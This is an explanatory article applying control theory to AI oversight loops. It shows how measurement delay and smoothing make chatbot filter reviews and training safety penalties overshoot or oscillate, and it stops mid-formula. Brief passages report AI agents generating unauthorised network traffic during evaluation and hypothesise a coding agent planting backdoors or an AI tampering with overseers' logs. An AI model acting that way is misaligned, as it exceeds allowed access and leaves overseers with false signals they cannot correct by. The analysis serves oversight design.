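# Oversight loops that act on delayed and smoothed measurements of harm

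## What an oversight loop is and why its measurements run late

An oversight loop is a repeating cycle in which people or software measure the harm an AI system does, compare the measurement with a limit, and change the system or its restrictions in response. For example, a company might tighten a chatbot's filter after a spate of bad answers and loosen it once the answers improve. Developers do something similar during training when they adjust how much weight the training objective gives to harmful output. In both cases the measurement runs late because someone has to notice the harm, count it and report it, and they often average the count with earlier ones to reduce noise. By the time a correction arrives, the system may be doing much more or much less harm than the measurement indicates. Late correction is an old engineering problem studied in control theory, the mathematics of using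 measurements of a system's behaviour to decide how to steer it.

### A chatbot reviewed every week

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot (the numbers here are invented). Each week, staff check a sample of 50,000 answers and count those that break the company's rules, for instance by giving practical instructions for violence. The company tolerates 20 harmful answers per 100,000. If the measured rate is higher, staff make the filters stricter. If it is lower, they relax them, because strict filters also block harmless questions.

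The *harm signal* is the number the staff act on, here the weekly count scaled to 100,000 answers. The *limit* is 20 harmful answers per 100,000. The *harm excess*, h, is the true harm rate minus the limit, so a chatbot that gives 30 harmful answers per 100,000 has h = 10, and one that gives 15 has h = −5. Staff see only an estimate of what h was some time ago. The *gain*, K, is how strongly they correct for each unit of measured excess. With K = 0.5, they adjust the filters by an amount that should remove half of the measured excess.

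The *delay*, τ, is the time between a harm and when its measurement can influence a correction that reaches users. For example, staff might grade each week's answers during the following week. Managers then agree on a change and engineers test it, which takes another week, and the new filter goes live the Monday after. A harmful answer in week 0 therefore cannot affect what users see until week 3. The delay includes the time taken to measure the harm, decide on a fix and put it into effect.

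Measuring is slow partly because good measurements take work. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) gives the example of drinking water. A test for leftover chlorine gives a quick hint of contamination, while laboratory analysis of water samples is more accurate but takes longer. Water utilities use both. The chatbot company has a similar choice between an automatic classifier that scores every answer immediately and human graders who need a week.

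A measurement can also go unused because nobody understands what it means. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only in July, after an audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general ratio from a single case, but the case shows that faster sensors alone would not have closed this gap of about two months.

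*Smoothing* adds a different kind of lateness. At the permitted rate, a sample of 50,000 answers contains ten harmful ones on average, and chance alone often moves that count by about three in either direction. To avoid reacting to this noise, staff average the measurements over several weeks. The time constant T is how far back the average effectively reaches. A longer T makes the average steadier but bases it on older data.

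### Feedback that settles and feedback that swings

The weekly review is an example of *negative feedback*, meaning that the correction pushes against the deviation: too much harm leads to stricter filters, and too little (in the sense of needlessly strict filters) leads to looser ones. Leaving chance aside, one line describes it:

h next week = h this week − K × (harm excess as measured)

Say that users discover a new trick and the harm rate jumps from 20 to 30. If staff could grade the answers and change the filters over a single weekend, with K = 0.5, the rate would fall from 30 to 25, 22.5, 21.25 and so on towards the limit. This loop is *stable*, meaning that a disturbance dies out instead of growing or persisting.

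With the two-week wait, the same staff following the same rule get a different result. The rate stays at 30 for weeks 0, 1 and 2, then falls to 25 in week 3 and to 20, the company's target, in week 4. But the filter that goes live in week 5 is based on the measurement from week 2, when the rate was still 30, so the rate drops to 15 and then to 12.5. This is *overshoot*, a correction that carries the system past its target. Customers now find the chatbot refusing reasonable questions, and staff relax the filters, again using old figures. By week 12 the rate is back up to nearly 26. Each swing is smaller than the last, so the loop is stable, but it takes months to settle a problem that would have taken a few weeks to fix without the wait.

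Suppose the staff instead try to remove the whole measured excess every week (K = 1). This would return the rate to 20 in one step if there were no delay, but the delay makes the swings grow until the filters reach their strictest setting, at which the harm rate is zero. The rate then repeats an eight-week pattern, climbing to 60, falling to zero, staying there for three weeks and climbing again. Control engineers call this a *limit cycle*, a swing of steady size that continues without any outside disturbance. The users' trick started this one, but someone who saw only the weekly figures might well conclude that attackers were returning every two months.

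Real companies move restrictions in both directions. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health and could now relax most of those limits (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). OpenAI also has something like a harm signal. By the company's own figures, an update cut the share of non-compliant answers in sensitive mental health conversations by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the topic (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). A year after Altman's remark, *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions again, on weapons information. These changes may not amount to a swing, because they concern different harms, and a company can reverse itself for commercial or political reasons as easily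 as because of late data.

### The same loop inside a training run

In training, time is measured in steps instead of weeks. At each step, the developers' software samples outputs from the model. A grader, usually another model, gives each output a cost score for how harmful it is, and the software then updates the model. The correction is the *safety penalty*, λ, an adjustable weight on harm in the training objective.

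| Part of the loop | Weekly chatbot review | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal | Harmful answers per 100,000 in the sample | Average cost score over a batch of outputs |
| Limit | 20 per 100,000 | Highest average cost the developers allow |
| Correction | Stricter or looser filters | Larger or smaller safety penalty λ |
| Gain | Share of the measured excess that staff try to remove each week | How far λ moves per unit of measured excess at each step |
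| Delay | Weeks spent on grading, deciding and release | Steps between an output and a change in the model that its score has influenced |
| Smoothing | Average over several weeks | Average over several batches |

The delay that matters is the number of corrections the software makes before the result of the first one comes in. By that count, a training run's measurements can be as late as a committee's, even though a training step may take only seconds. Each correction also takes time to work, because a larger λ changes the model only gradually, through the updates that follow.

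### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson did much to bring this way of thinking into safety engineering. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce constraints on a system's behavior, not only as the result of a broken part. A controller, whether a thermostat or a government agency, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the thing it controls. Many accidents happen when that model doesn't match reality. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for instance, registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines.

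Leveson warns that time lags can make the model wrong. Every control loop has them, both between taking a measurement and receiving it and between issuing a command and seeing the process change. Safety standards can take years to revise and may lag behind the technology throughout. She adds that a controller must predict when action will be needed if the process is slow to respond, and when an earlier action has taken effect if the feedback is slow. The chatbot staff failed to recognize that their earlier changes had taken effect when they corrected in week 5 for an excess that those changes had already removed. Leveson also cites a basic principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

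System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a STAMP-based method for finding hazards in advance. Analysts draw the control loops and ask how each control action could become unsafe. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways: the controller omits a necessary action, takes an unsafe one, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. Stale measurements lead quite directly to errors of timing and duration.

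Several researchers have since applied the method to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, used it on an AI coding agent that might plant backdoors, and found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tabulated ways human overseers could lose control of a system containing AI. The causes include delayed feedback and delayed control actions. They expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome, because an AI system may act much faster than the people in charge of it. Overseers too slow to react would have to predict instead, and their predictions about a complex and fast AI system may be poor. In another scenario, overseers relax a safeguard after a period that was quiet only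 by luck. Staff at the chatbot company would do this if they loosened the filters in a week when the sample happened to miss the harmful answers.

The evidence behind this work is fairly thin. Barrett and colleagues tried their table on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. They covered only systems already in operation and under direct human control, and left out regulators and management layers. They also don't claim that their framework is the best available.

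A 2026 essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the same ideas on a larger scale. Its author, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks whether each overseer can adequately sense, understand, decide and act, and considers slow regulation especially dangerous in a field that moves as fast as AI. The essay adds that a capable AI system can interfere with its overseers, a problem water utilities do not face. If the system tampered with the logs its overseers rely on, for example, the harm signal would be false as well as late.

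Researchers well beyond this school now commonly describe oversight as a loop. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "control" in the engineering sense, often meaning a feedback loop, to organise research on monitoring and intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its hospital example, a radiologist can override a single AI reading, while a governance committee that looks at patterns across many patients can restrict the tool to certain groups. These are two loops around one system, and the committee's is likely to be much slower.

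Hazard analysis can list "too late" among the dangers, but it doesn't quantify how late is too late, which depends on how strongly the overseer corrects and how the system responds. In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research for roughly this reason. Much existing work, he argues, reports observations about particular models and gives no guarantee that carries over to others. His example is a toy training run in which an optimiser adjusts the model's weights at each step, random noise disturbs them, and a noisy safety score depends on them in a known and linear way. A standard filter estimates the weights from the scores, and a controller uses the estimate to hold the score near its target at the lowest expected cost. The example shows how one might write training as a control problem, but it includes no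 delay, since each score reflects the current weights. Eslami and Yu (2026) do include delay in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, but there the AI agent is inside the controller, and the delays come from its own reasoning and tool use.

### Doubts about the borrowing

Control theory earned its reputation on aircraft and chemical plants, which engineers can describe with reliable equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for a large language model, let alone for a model together with millions of users. Perrier reports the objection that these models have billions of parameters, respond nonlinearly, and behave in ways that resist formal modelling. He replies that whole branches of control theory exist to deal with uncertainty, and that even an approximate model can yield useful bounds. This seems right, but robust control, the branch that aims to guarantee stability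 despite errors in the model, requires a bound on the size of those errors, and somebody would have to establish that bound for a deployed chatbot.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and describes AI governance as a complex adaptive system, in which small rule changes can have large effects, large ones may achieve little, and more control does not always mean less harm. If that holds, the feedback may not even be negative, since stricter filters might teach users to disguise their requests and so raise the harm rate. But the paper also lists delayed effects among the defining features of such systems, so delay still matters. And for a loop as simple as the chatbot's, we don't need complete equations to conclude that late and forceful correction produces swings. Staff need to know which way the harm rate moves when they tighten the filters, roughly how far it can move,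 and how long they wait to find out. They can estimate all three by trying changes on a small share of users, though predicting the size of the swings precisely would require much more.

The other doubt is that a loop needs a measure of harm and a limit on it, and people may not agree on either. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) support using STAMP for AI but ask whether describing social and ethical harms in the language of safety engineering narrows what people mean by them. They argue that whether a system is acceptable depends on which losses one chooses to count, and they want that choice open to democratic discussion. They cite an algorithm that allocated medical care using past spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Even with no delay,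 a feedback loop based on past spending would have controlled the wrong quantity.

The limit is no easier to settle. Barrett and colleagues note that governments, companies and civil society may never agree on safety constraints, because they value different things and know different things about the systems. Control theory is little help here because it takes the signal and the limit as given. It can show whether a loop will hold the signal near the limit despite the delay. If the company's limit of 20 harmful answers per 100,000 is far too high, even a loop with no delay will keep the harm rate near that limit.

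## How delay turns correction into oscillation

In the simplest case, whether a loop can hold the harm rate near its limit depends on one number, the gain multiplied by the delay. The algebra is easiest if the chatbot's staff adjust the filters continuously, as if by turning a dial, instead of once a week. The gain k is then a rate: with k = 0.3 per week, a measured excess of 10 pushes the harm rate down by 3 a week. The loop is

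h′(t) = −k h(t − τ)

where h′(t) is the speed at which the harm excess is changing at time t. The correction pushes against the excess as it stood a time τ ago.

### From smooth return to growing swings

Without delay (τ = 0), the solution is h(t) = h(0)e^(−kt), which shrinks smoothly towards zero. Raising the gain k makes it shrink faster and never makes it oscillate.

With a delay, we can look for solutions of the form e^(λt). Substituting this into the equation gives λ = −k e^(−λτ). Multiplying by τ and writing x for λτ turns this into

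x e^x = −kτ

The gain and the delay now appear only as a product, so a company that halves its delay can double its gain and be exactly as stable as before.

Smooth decay requires a real, negative x. The minimum of x e^x is −1/e, at x = −1, so such an x exists only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. If kτ is larger, every solution keeps crossing the limit. A loop that was steady before a sudden jump returns to the limit without overshoot when kτ is below 1/e.

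A swing of steady size corresponds to λ = iω, where ω is the swing's frequency in radians per week. The equation then splits into two conditions, cos ωτ = 0 and ω = k sin ωτ. As the delay τ grows from zero, both are first met when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. One full swing then takes 2π/ω = 4τ, or four times the delay.

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) sets out the same regimes. The swings are damped when k times the delay is between 1/e and π/2, periodic at π/2, and grow without bound above it. In 1950, N. D. Hayes worked out the conditions under which equations of this family are stable, and some authors still call this one the Hayes equation. For staff with k = 0.3 per week, overshoot begins once the delay exceeds about 1.2 weeks, and the swings grow once it exceeds about 5.2 weeks.

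### Why a quarter-cycle of lag feeds the swing

Suppose the harm rate is already swinging above and below the limit. A quarter of a cycle after its peak, it crosses the limit on the way down, and after another quarter it reaches its lowest point. With no delay, the downward push is strongest at the peak and falls to zero as the rate reaches the limit. The push always opposes the deviation, and the swing dies out.

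A push delayed by a quarter of a cycle is strongest just as the rate crosses the limit, when no correction is needed. Half of the push comes before the crossing and brings the rate back towards the limit, while the other half comes afterwards and drives the rate further below it. The two halves cancel, so the swing stays the same size. With any longer delay, most of the push comes after the crossing and makes the swing larger.

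A delayed loop can settle even though every delay τ is a quarter-cycle for the swing with period 4τ. This is because the corrections work by accumulating, and a fast swing reverses before much correction has built up. One trip around the loop multiplies the size of a swing of frequency ω by k/ω. For the swing with period 4τ, this factor is kτ divided by π/2, and the swing shrinks on each trip if the factor is below one.

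This is an example of a test that the engineer Harry Nyquist published in 1932. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes the test as cutting the loop open, feeding in a wave and looking at what comes back. If the wave returns with the same size and timing, it can sustain itself when the loop is closed again.

### The same loop in weekly steps

The weekly rule from the earlier chatbot example is the step-by-step version of the delay equation:

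h(n+1) = h(n) − K h(n−d)

Here n counts weeks and d is the age of the measurement in weeks, which was 2 in that example. The loop is stable if K lies between 0 and

2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

The ecologists Levin and May (1976) published this limit in *A note on difference-delay equations*. It can be derived by substituting h(n) = zⁿ, which gives z^d (z − 1) = −K. At the limit, z has size one, so the swing neither grows nor shrinks. The limit is 2 for d = 0, 1 for d = 1, about 0.618 for d = 2 and about 0.445 for d = 3. One full swing at the limit takes 4d + 2 weeks.

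*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) shows that π/(2d + 1) is a good approximation for any d of at least 1. This equals π/2 divided by d + ½, so the weekly loop behaves much like the continuous one with a delay of d + ½ weeks.

Suppose the chatbot company adds a legal sign-off that takes a week, so d rises from 2 to 3. The staff's gain of 0.5 used to produce fading swings. It is now above the limit, so the swings will grow even though the staff respond no more strongly than before. The table gives the harm excess under three other gains after a new trick raises the harm rate by 10 in week 0.

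| Week | K = 0.1 | K = 0.3 | K = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 1.0 | −8.0 |
| 8 | 5.1 | −4.1 | −16.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | −5.6 | −10.4 |
| 12 | 2.5 | −3.8 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 23.2 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 19.7 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 2.9 | −4.4 |

The first four corrections, in weeks 4 to 7, all use measurements taken before any correction took effect, so each removes K times the original excess of 10. Together they remove 4 with K = 0.1, but with K = 0.3 and K = 0.6 they remove 12 and 24, which is more than the whole excess.

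With K = 0.1 the excess decays smoothly. This is nearly the largest gain that avoids overshoot, which is d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), or about 0.105 for d = 3, the weekly counterpart of the 1/e threshold. With K = 0.3 the rate overshoots to 5.6 below the limit, rebounds to 2.9 above it and falls to about 1.5 below it in week 26, so each swing is about half the size of the one before. With K = 0.6 the excess reaches 24.4 in week 15, more than double the excess the staff set out to correct.

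The cautious gain, however, reduces the excess more slowly. In week 8, staff using K = 0.1 still have half of the original excess, while those using K = 0.3 have already gone below the limit. Some overshoot may be worth accepting if reducing harm is the priority and needless refusals do little damage.

### Tests on neural networks

The weekly rule also describes neural networks that learn from stale gradients. A gradient shows how to change a network's weights to reduce its error. To keep their hardware busy, developers sometimes apply gradients computed for an older version of the weights. Near a minimum of the error, the weights' distance from that minimum follows the weekly rule, with K equal to the learning rate (the size of each step) times the curvature of the error.

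Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved the limit for this setting in *PipeMare*. In their one-dimensional simulation, training diverged quickly at a delay of ten steps with K = 0.2, which is above the limit of about 0.15 that the formula gives for that delay. In a linear regression with 12 variables on a real dataset, the learning rate at which training diverged fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as predicted.

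Giladi and colleagues then tested a real network, an image classifier. They trained it without delay for 10,000 passes through its data, until it settled, then introduced a delay and checked whether it left its minimum. The highest learning rate at which it stayed there was again inversely proportional to the delay. They also calculated the effect of delays that vary at random, as review times do in any company, and found that the limit still scales with the inverse of the average delay.

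However, inverse scaling doesn't prove that a loop is oscillating. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) covers a reinforcement-learning method for language models in which a periodically refreshed copy of the model being trained generates the outputs. The largest stable learning rate fell roughly as one over the number of updates between refreshes, but the paper attributes this to a persistent drift in one direction, sustained by positive feedback. According to the paper, a lower learning rate may also only postpone the collapse, so a run may look stable just because it ended too soon.

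### How much delay a stable loop can spare

A small change can make a loop just inside the limit unstable. Engineers measure how far a loop is from the limit by its *phase margin*, the additional lag that would make it oscillate steadily. They express it as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle, and measure it at the frequency where a wave returns the same size as it went in. In the continuous loop that frequency is k, and the delay there adds a lag of kτ radians, or about 57° times kτ. The loop reaches the limit when this lag is 90°, so the phase margin is 90° minus the lag.

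Åström and Murray consider a phase margin of 30° to 60° reasonable, which here means a kτ between about 1.05 and 0.52. In the weekly example, K = 0.1 leaves a margin of about 70° and K = 0.3 leaves about 30°, the bottom of that range. With K = 0.3, the loop would stay stable if the delay grew by one week, since the limit on K for d = 4 is about 0.347. A second extra week would lower the limit to 0.285, and the swings would grow.

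The same textbook recommends keeping the gain at no more than half the value at which the loop becomes unstable. With d = 3, that would keep K at or below about 0.22. This margin matters because staff choose only part of the gain, and the rest depends on how the chatbot and its users respond. Åström and Murray give an example from Internet congestion control, in which computers send data more slowly when a router drops packets. With the delay fixed, their model becomes unstable as the link's capacity rises. Similarly, a filter change that removes 30 percent of the excess today might remove half of it after a model update.

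A shrinking margin can be hard to notice. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports test flights of small drones with increasingly damaged propellers. With 10 percent of the blade tip missing, a drone followed its path almost as well as an undamaged one. At 15 percent it occasionally flew out of control, and near 30 percent it did so consistently. Over 247 flights, the warning appeared in the rotor speeds but not in the flight path. As damage increased, each rotor speed reading resembled the previous one more closely, a sign that the drone was recovering more slowly from small disturbances. An overseer could look for the same sign in a harm signal without a model of the AI system. But a drone produces many readings per flight and a weekly review produces only 52 a year, so the warning might well come after the swings.

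### Why caps produce a steady swing

If the K = 0.6 column continued, the excess in week 20 would be about −31. With a limit of 20, the harm rate would be about −11 per 100,000, which is impossible. As in the earlier example with K = 1, the rate instead stops falling at zero and a limit cycle follows. Here the rate swings between zero and about 52 per 100,000 roughly every twelve weeks.

A cap stops the growth because it weakens the correction relative to a large swing. Small swings never reach the cap, so they are corrected at the full gain of 0.6 and grow. Once the correction reaches the cap, further growth lowers the effective gain, and the growth ends when the effective gain has dropped to the stability limit. Usai's (2008) lecture slides, *Describing Function analysis of nonlinear systems*, show a loop that diverges without a cap on its correction and oscillates at a bounded size with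 one.

We can estimate the size of the cycle in advance. Suppose staff treat any measured excess above T as if it were T, and likewise below −T. For a swing of height A, larger than T, the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) give the fraction of the gain that remains as

N(A) = (2/π) [arcsin(T/A) + (T/A) √(1 − (T/A)²)]

Let T be 10, so that with K = 0.6 no weekly change exceeds 6 per 100,000. The swing stops growing when 0.6 × N(A) = 0.445, which happens at a height of about 16. This method is approximate because it treats the swing as a pure wave, but running the weekly rule directly gives the same height, with the harm rate moving between 4 and 36 per 100,000 every 14 weeks. The cap gives a smaller swing than the filters' own floor does, but it slows the response to a real emergency. An outbreak that added 100 harmful answers per 100,000 would take at least 17 weeks to correct.

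An overseer with only two settings, such as on and off for a feature, is an extreme case. If the harm rate falls at a fixed speed while the feature is off and rises at the same speed while it is on, any delay produces a limit cycle. On each side of the limit, the rate moves away for a time τ before the switch takes effect, then takes another τ to return. The period is again 4τ, and the rate swings above and below the limit by the speed times the delay.

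Such cycles also occur without hard caps. *Response of an oscillatory differential delay equation to a single stimulus* (2015) describes a broad class of delayed loops with a bounded response. If the balance point of such a loop is unstable, the loop has a repeating swing that crosses that point at intervals longer than the delay. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, analyses a population in which breaking the rules is advantageous until an authority, working from an old count, punishes it. Near its balance point, the model reduces to the delay equation above, with the same threshold of π/2. The probability of punishment rises smoothly with the count, and Itkin proves that the cycle then starts at size zero and grows gradually as the delay passes the threshold.

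A hard cap doesn't weaken the correction until the swing reaches it, so once the gain K passes the limit, the swing grows all the way to the cap. Staff who raise K in small steps to see what happens could go from fading swings to a full-sized cycle in a single step.

### Loops that stay stable at every delay

Some loops stay stable however late their information is. Alboszta and Miękisz's *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* compares two models of a population choosing between two strategies. In the first, players imitate whichever strategy earned more some time ago, and the population settles if the delay is short but swings if it is long. In the second, payoffs earned some time ago determine how many new players take up each strategy now, and the population settles at every delay. Each step in the second model moves the population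 part of the way towards a target based on old data. That target is never on the far side of the balance point from the old state, so old data can slow the approach to balance but can't make the swings grow.

Harm that fades by itself also helps, for instance when users lose interest in a trick. If the excess fades at a rate a while the delayed correction acts at a rate b, the equation becomes

h′(t) = −a h(t) − b h(t − τ)

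This loop is stable at every delay if b is positive and the fading rate a is at least as large as b, according to the conditions in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014). With b = 0.3 per week and no fading, the loop is stable only for delays shorter than about 5.2 weeks. Fading at 0.2 per week raises that limit to about 10.3 weeks, and fading at 0.3 removes it. An automatic filter that reacts immediately to current harm would have the same effect as fading. Harm that grows by itself lowers the limit.

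The staff could also change how they correct. So far they have adjusted whatever filter setting was already in place, which makes the strictness of the filters a running total of past corrections. This is *integral control*. Suppose they instead set the filters afresh each week, starting from a fixed baseline and tightening in proportion to the latest measurement. With d = 3, after the trick adds 10 to the harm rate, the loop becomes

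h(n) = 10 − K h(n−4)

Each trip around this loop multiplies a deviation by K, so the loop settles whenever K is between 0 and 1, whatever the delay. With K = 0.5, a gain that causes growing swings under integral control, the excess goes from 10 to 5, then to 7.5, and settles at about 6.7. It stays there, a third above the limit, for as long as the trick works. Åström and Murray show that integral control removes this kind of lasting error, provided the loop settles. A company that wants to bring the harm rate back to its limit without knowing in advance how strict the filters must be therefore needs corrections that accumulate, which delay can destabilise.

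## What smoothing adds to the delay

The harm counts in the last examples were exact, but real ones are noisy, so the chatbot's staff average several weeks together. At the limit of 20 harmful answers per 100,000, chance typically moves a single weekly reading up or down by about 6. Averaging reduces that error but adds to the delay, because the average includes older readings. This added lag destabilizes a loop less than the same amount of pure waiting, but it can still make the loop swing.

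### Two kinds of average

A *moving average* over a window of W weeks is the plain mean of the last W readings. An *exponentially weighted average* moves a fixed fraction w of the way from its old value towards each new reading x:

m(n) = w x(n) + (1 − w) m(n−1)

The newest reading has weight w, the one before it w(1 − w), and so on. Old readings count for less and less but never drop out. Developers often smooth the cost scores in a training run this way.

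If the chance errors are independent from week to week, a moving average reduces their variance to 1/W of its original size. The exponential average reduces it to w/(2 − w) of its original size in the long run. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives this formula and uses the average as the basis for alarm rules. Neither kind of averaging removes errors that persist, such as those of a grader who is too strict for months.

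The lag is the average age of the readings. In a moving window, the readings are between 0 and W − 1 weeks old, so the lag is (W − 1)/2 weeks. For the exponential average, it is (1 − w)/w weeks. Textbooks often give figures one period higher because they measure age from the period being forecast, as *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) does.

With w = 0.05, the variance falls to 0.05/1.95, or 1/39, of its unsmoothed value. The typical error in the chatbot's reading drops from about 6 per 100,000 to about 1, but the smoothing adds a mean lag of 19 weeks. A moving average over 39 weeks has exactly the same noise and lag. The two averages match in this way whenever w = 2/(W + 1), and the University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory*, a set of teaching pages, also finds that matching them for noise matches them for lag. With either average, halving the typical error takes about four times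 the window and so roughly four times the lag.

Nau shows the trade-off on a noisy series of 99 observations with a slow cycle. Forecasting each value from the previous one alone gave a typical error of 122. A five-period moving average reduced this to 102, but a nineteen-period one raised it to 118 because it trailed the turning points by ten periods. The exponential average did best at a weight of about 0.3, with an error of 98, and nearly as well at weights between 0.2 and 0.5. So a wide range of moderate smoothing may be about equally good, at least for a forecaster whose forecasts don't change the series. This may not hold for the chatbot's staff, because they do change the series.

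### A short spike in a smoothed series

Suppose a new trick raises the harm rate from 20 to 120 for one week and then stops working. With w = 0.05, the smoothed rate rises only to 25. If the trick worked for four weeks, the smoothed rate would reach about 39. If the rise were permanent, the smoothed rate would take 14 weeks to reflect half of it and 45 weeks to reflect 90 percent.

The average also falls slowly after a spike. Fourteen weeks after the one-week spike, about half of the small rise remains. In a 39-week moving average, the same spike adds 2.6 for 39 weeks, and then the full 2.6 disappears in a single week, although nothing happened in that week. Nau considers these sudden drops a disadvantage of the moving average. Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users, no matter how quickly the overseer computes them.

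Smoothing spreads the spike out without removing any of it. The smoothed rate's excess above 20, summed over the later weeks, is 100, the same as in the raw data. Because corrections accumulate, staff who act on the smoothed rate tighten the filters by as much as staff who act on the raw one, unless later readings offset the tightening. Those who act on the smoothed rate do most of the tightening months after the trick has stopped working.

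### An average inside the loop

In continuous time, a loop that corrects on an exponential average m of the harm excess h is

T m′ = h − m

h′ = −k m

The time constant T is the mean age of the data in the average. Leave out any other delay for the moment. Trying solutions of the form e^(st) gives T s² + s + k = 0, so

s = [−1 ± √(1 − 4kT)] / (2T)

Both roots have a negative real part for every positive k and T, so this loop is always stable. But when kT exceeds 1/4, the roots become complex and the loop overshoots. For staff with k = 0.3 per week, this happens once T exceeds about 0.83 weeks.

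With T = 4 weeks, after a sudden excess of 10, the harm rate falls to 2.0 below the limit about 13 weeks later. With a pure delay of four weeks and the same gain, it would fall to 7.0 below. The average starts to respond weakly as soon as the harm rate jumps, while a pure delay gives staff no sign of the jump for four weeks.

A moving average allows a much smaller gain than an exponential average. In the weekly rule with no other delay, a moving average over W weeks makes the swings grow once the gain K exceeds 2W sin²(π/2W), which is about 0.126 for a 39-week window. An exponential average with the same noise and mean lag allows any K up to 78, far more than staff would use. Corrections sustain a swing when the average delays it by a quarter of a cycle, and the two averages shrink such swings by different amounts. The moving average delays a swing by a quarter of a cycle when the swing lasts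 twice the window, and it leaves that swing at 64 percent of its size. The exponential average approaches a quarter-cycle lag only for swings so fast that it almost erases them.

### Smoothing on top of a delay

Real overseers have both. If the smoothed signal also arrives a time τ late, the second equation becomes h′(t) = −k m(t − τ), and the loop's solutions satisfy

s(1 + sT) = −k e^(−sτ)

At the edge of stability s = iω, as in the loop without smoothing. Matching the angles of the two sides, and then their sizes, gives

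ωτ + arctan(ωT) = π/2

k = ω √(1 + ω²T²)

The first line is the condition that the delay and the average together hold the swing back by a quarter of a cycle. The second gives the gain at which the swing returns at full size. With τ = 2 weeks and no smoothing, the highest stable gain is π/4, or about 0.785 per week. Adding an average with T = 4 weeks gives ω ≈ 0.327 and lowers the highest stable gain to about 0.54. The swing at the stability limit also slows, from one every 8 weeks to one every 19. Smoothing has less effect on the weekly rule with a two-week-old measurement. An average with w = 0.2, which also has a mean lag of four weeks, lowers that rule's highest stable K from 0.618 to about 0.525.

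The table compares two ways of adding time to a loop that already has a two-week delay.

| Weeks added | Highest stable gain if added as smoothing | Highest stable gain if added as pure delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The smoothing column never falls below 0.5, which is 1/τ. To see why, rewrite the first condition as ωT = cot(ωτ) and put it into the second. This gives

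kτ = ωτ / sin(ωτ)

An angle between 0 and π/2 is always larger than its sine, so kτ at the edge of stability is always above 1. The highest stable gain therefore stays above 1/τ, however long the smoothing. Smoothing can reduce it by at most 36 percent from its unsmoothed value, whereas increasing the pure delay can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

This is a case of a more general result. An average amounts to a mixture of delays, since it depends partly on this week's reading, partly on last week's and so on. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, proved that if a loop is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable with any mixture of delays that has the same mean. He did this by showing that the most destabilising mixture needs only two delays, one of them zero, and that the loop is stable even with that mixture. Other mathematicians had already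 settled the case where harm does not fade by itself, which is the chatbot's case. For a moving window, *Delayed Feedback Control near Hopf Bifurcation* (2008) traces the advantage to the same inequality between an angle and its sine.

An overseer who knows only the mean delay can therefore treat all of it as a fixed wait and get a gain that is certain to be stable. In the example, the mean is 2 + 4 = 6 weeks, which gives a gain of 0.26, less than half the largest gain that keeps the loop stable. However, *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* notes counterexamples to the broader principle that more spread is always better.

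### When stable is not good enough

A loop within the stability limit can still take a long time to settle. With k = 0.3 and a two-week delay, the phase margin (the extra lag that would make the loop swing steadily) is about 56°. Four weeks of smoothing reduce it to about 23°, below the 30° to 60° that Åström and Murray consider reasonable. Twenty-six weeks reduce it to about 8°. The gain is still well below the limit of 0.51 in the table, but after a disturbance each full swing lasts more than a year, and each swing to one side is about four fifths as large as the one before. Most companies would change a chatbot's filters before the swings died out.

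The guarantee also depends on how simple the loop is. Suppose the harm rate responds gradually to a filter change, with a time constant of its own, R, perhaps because users take time to abandon a trick. Even with no pure delay, the loop is then stable only if

k < 1/T + 1/R

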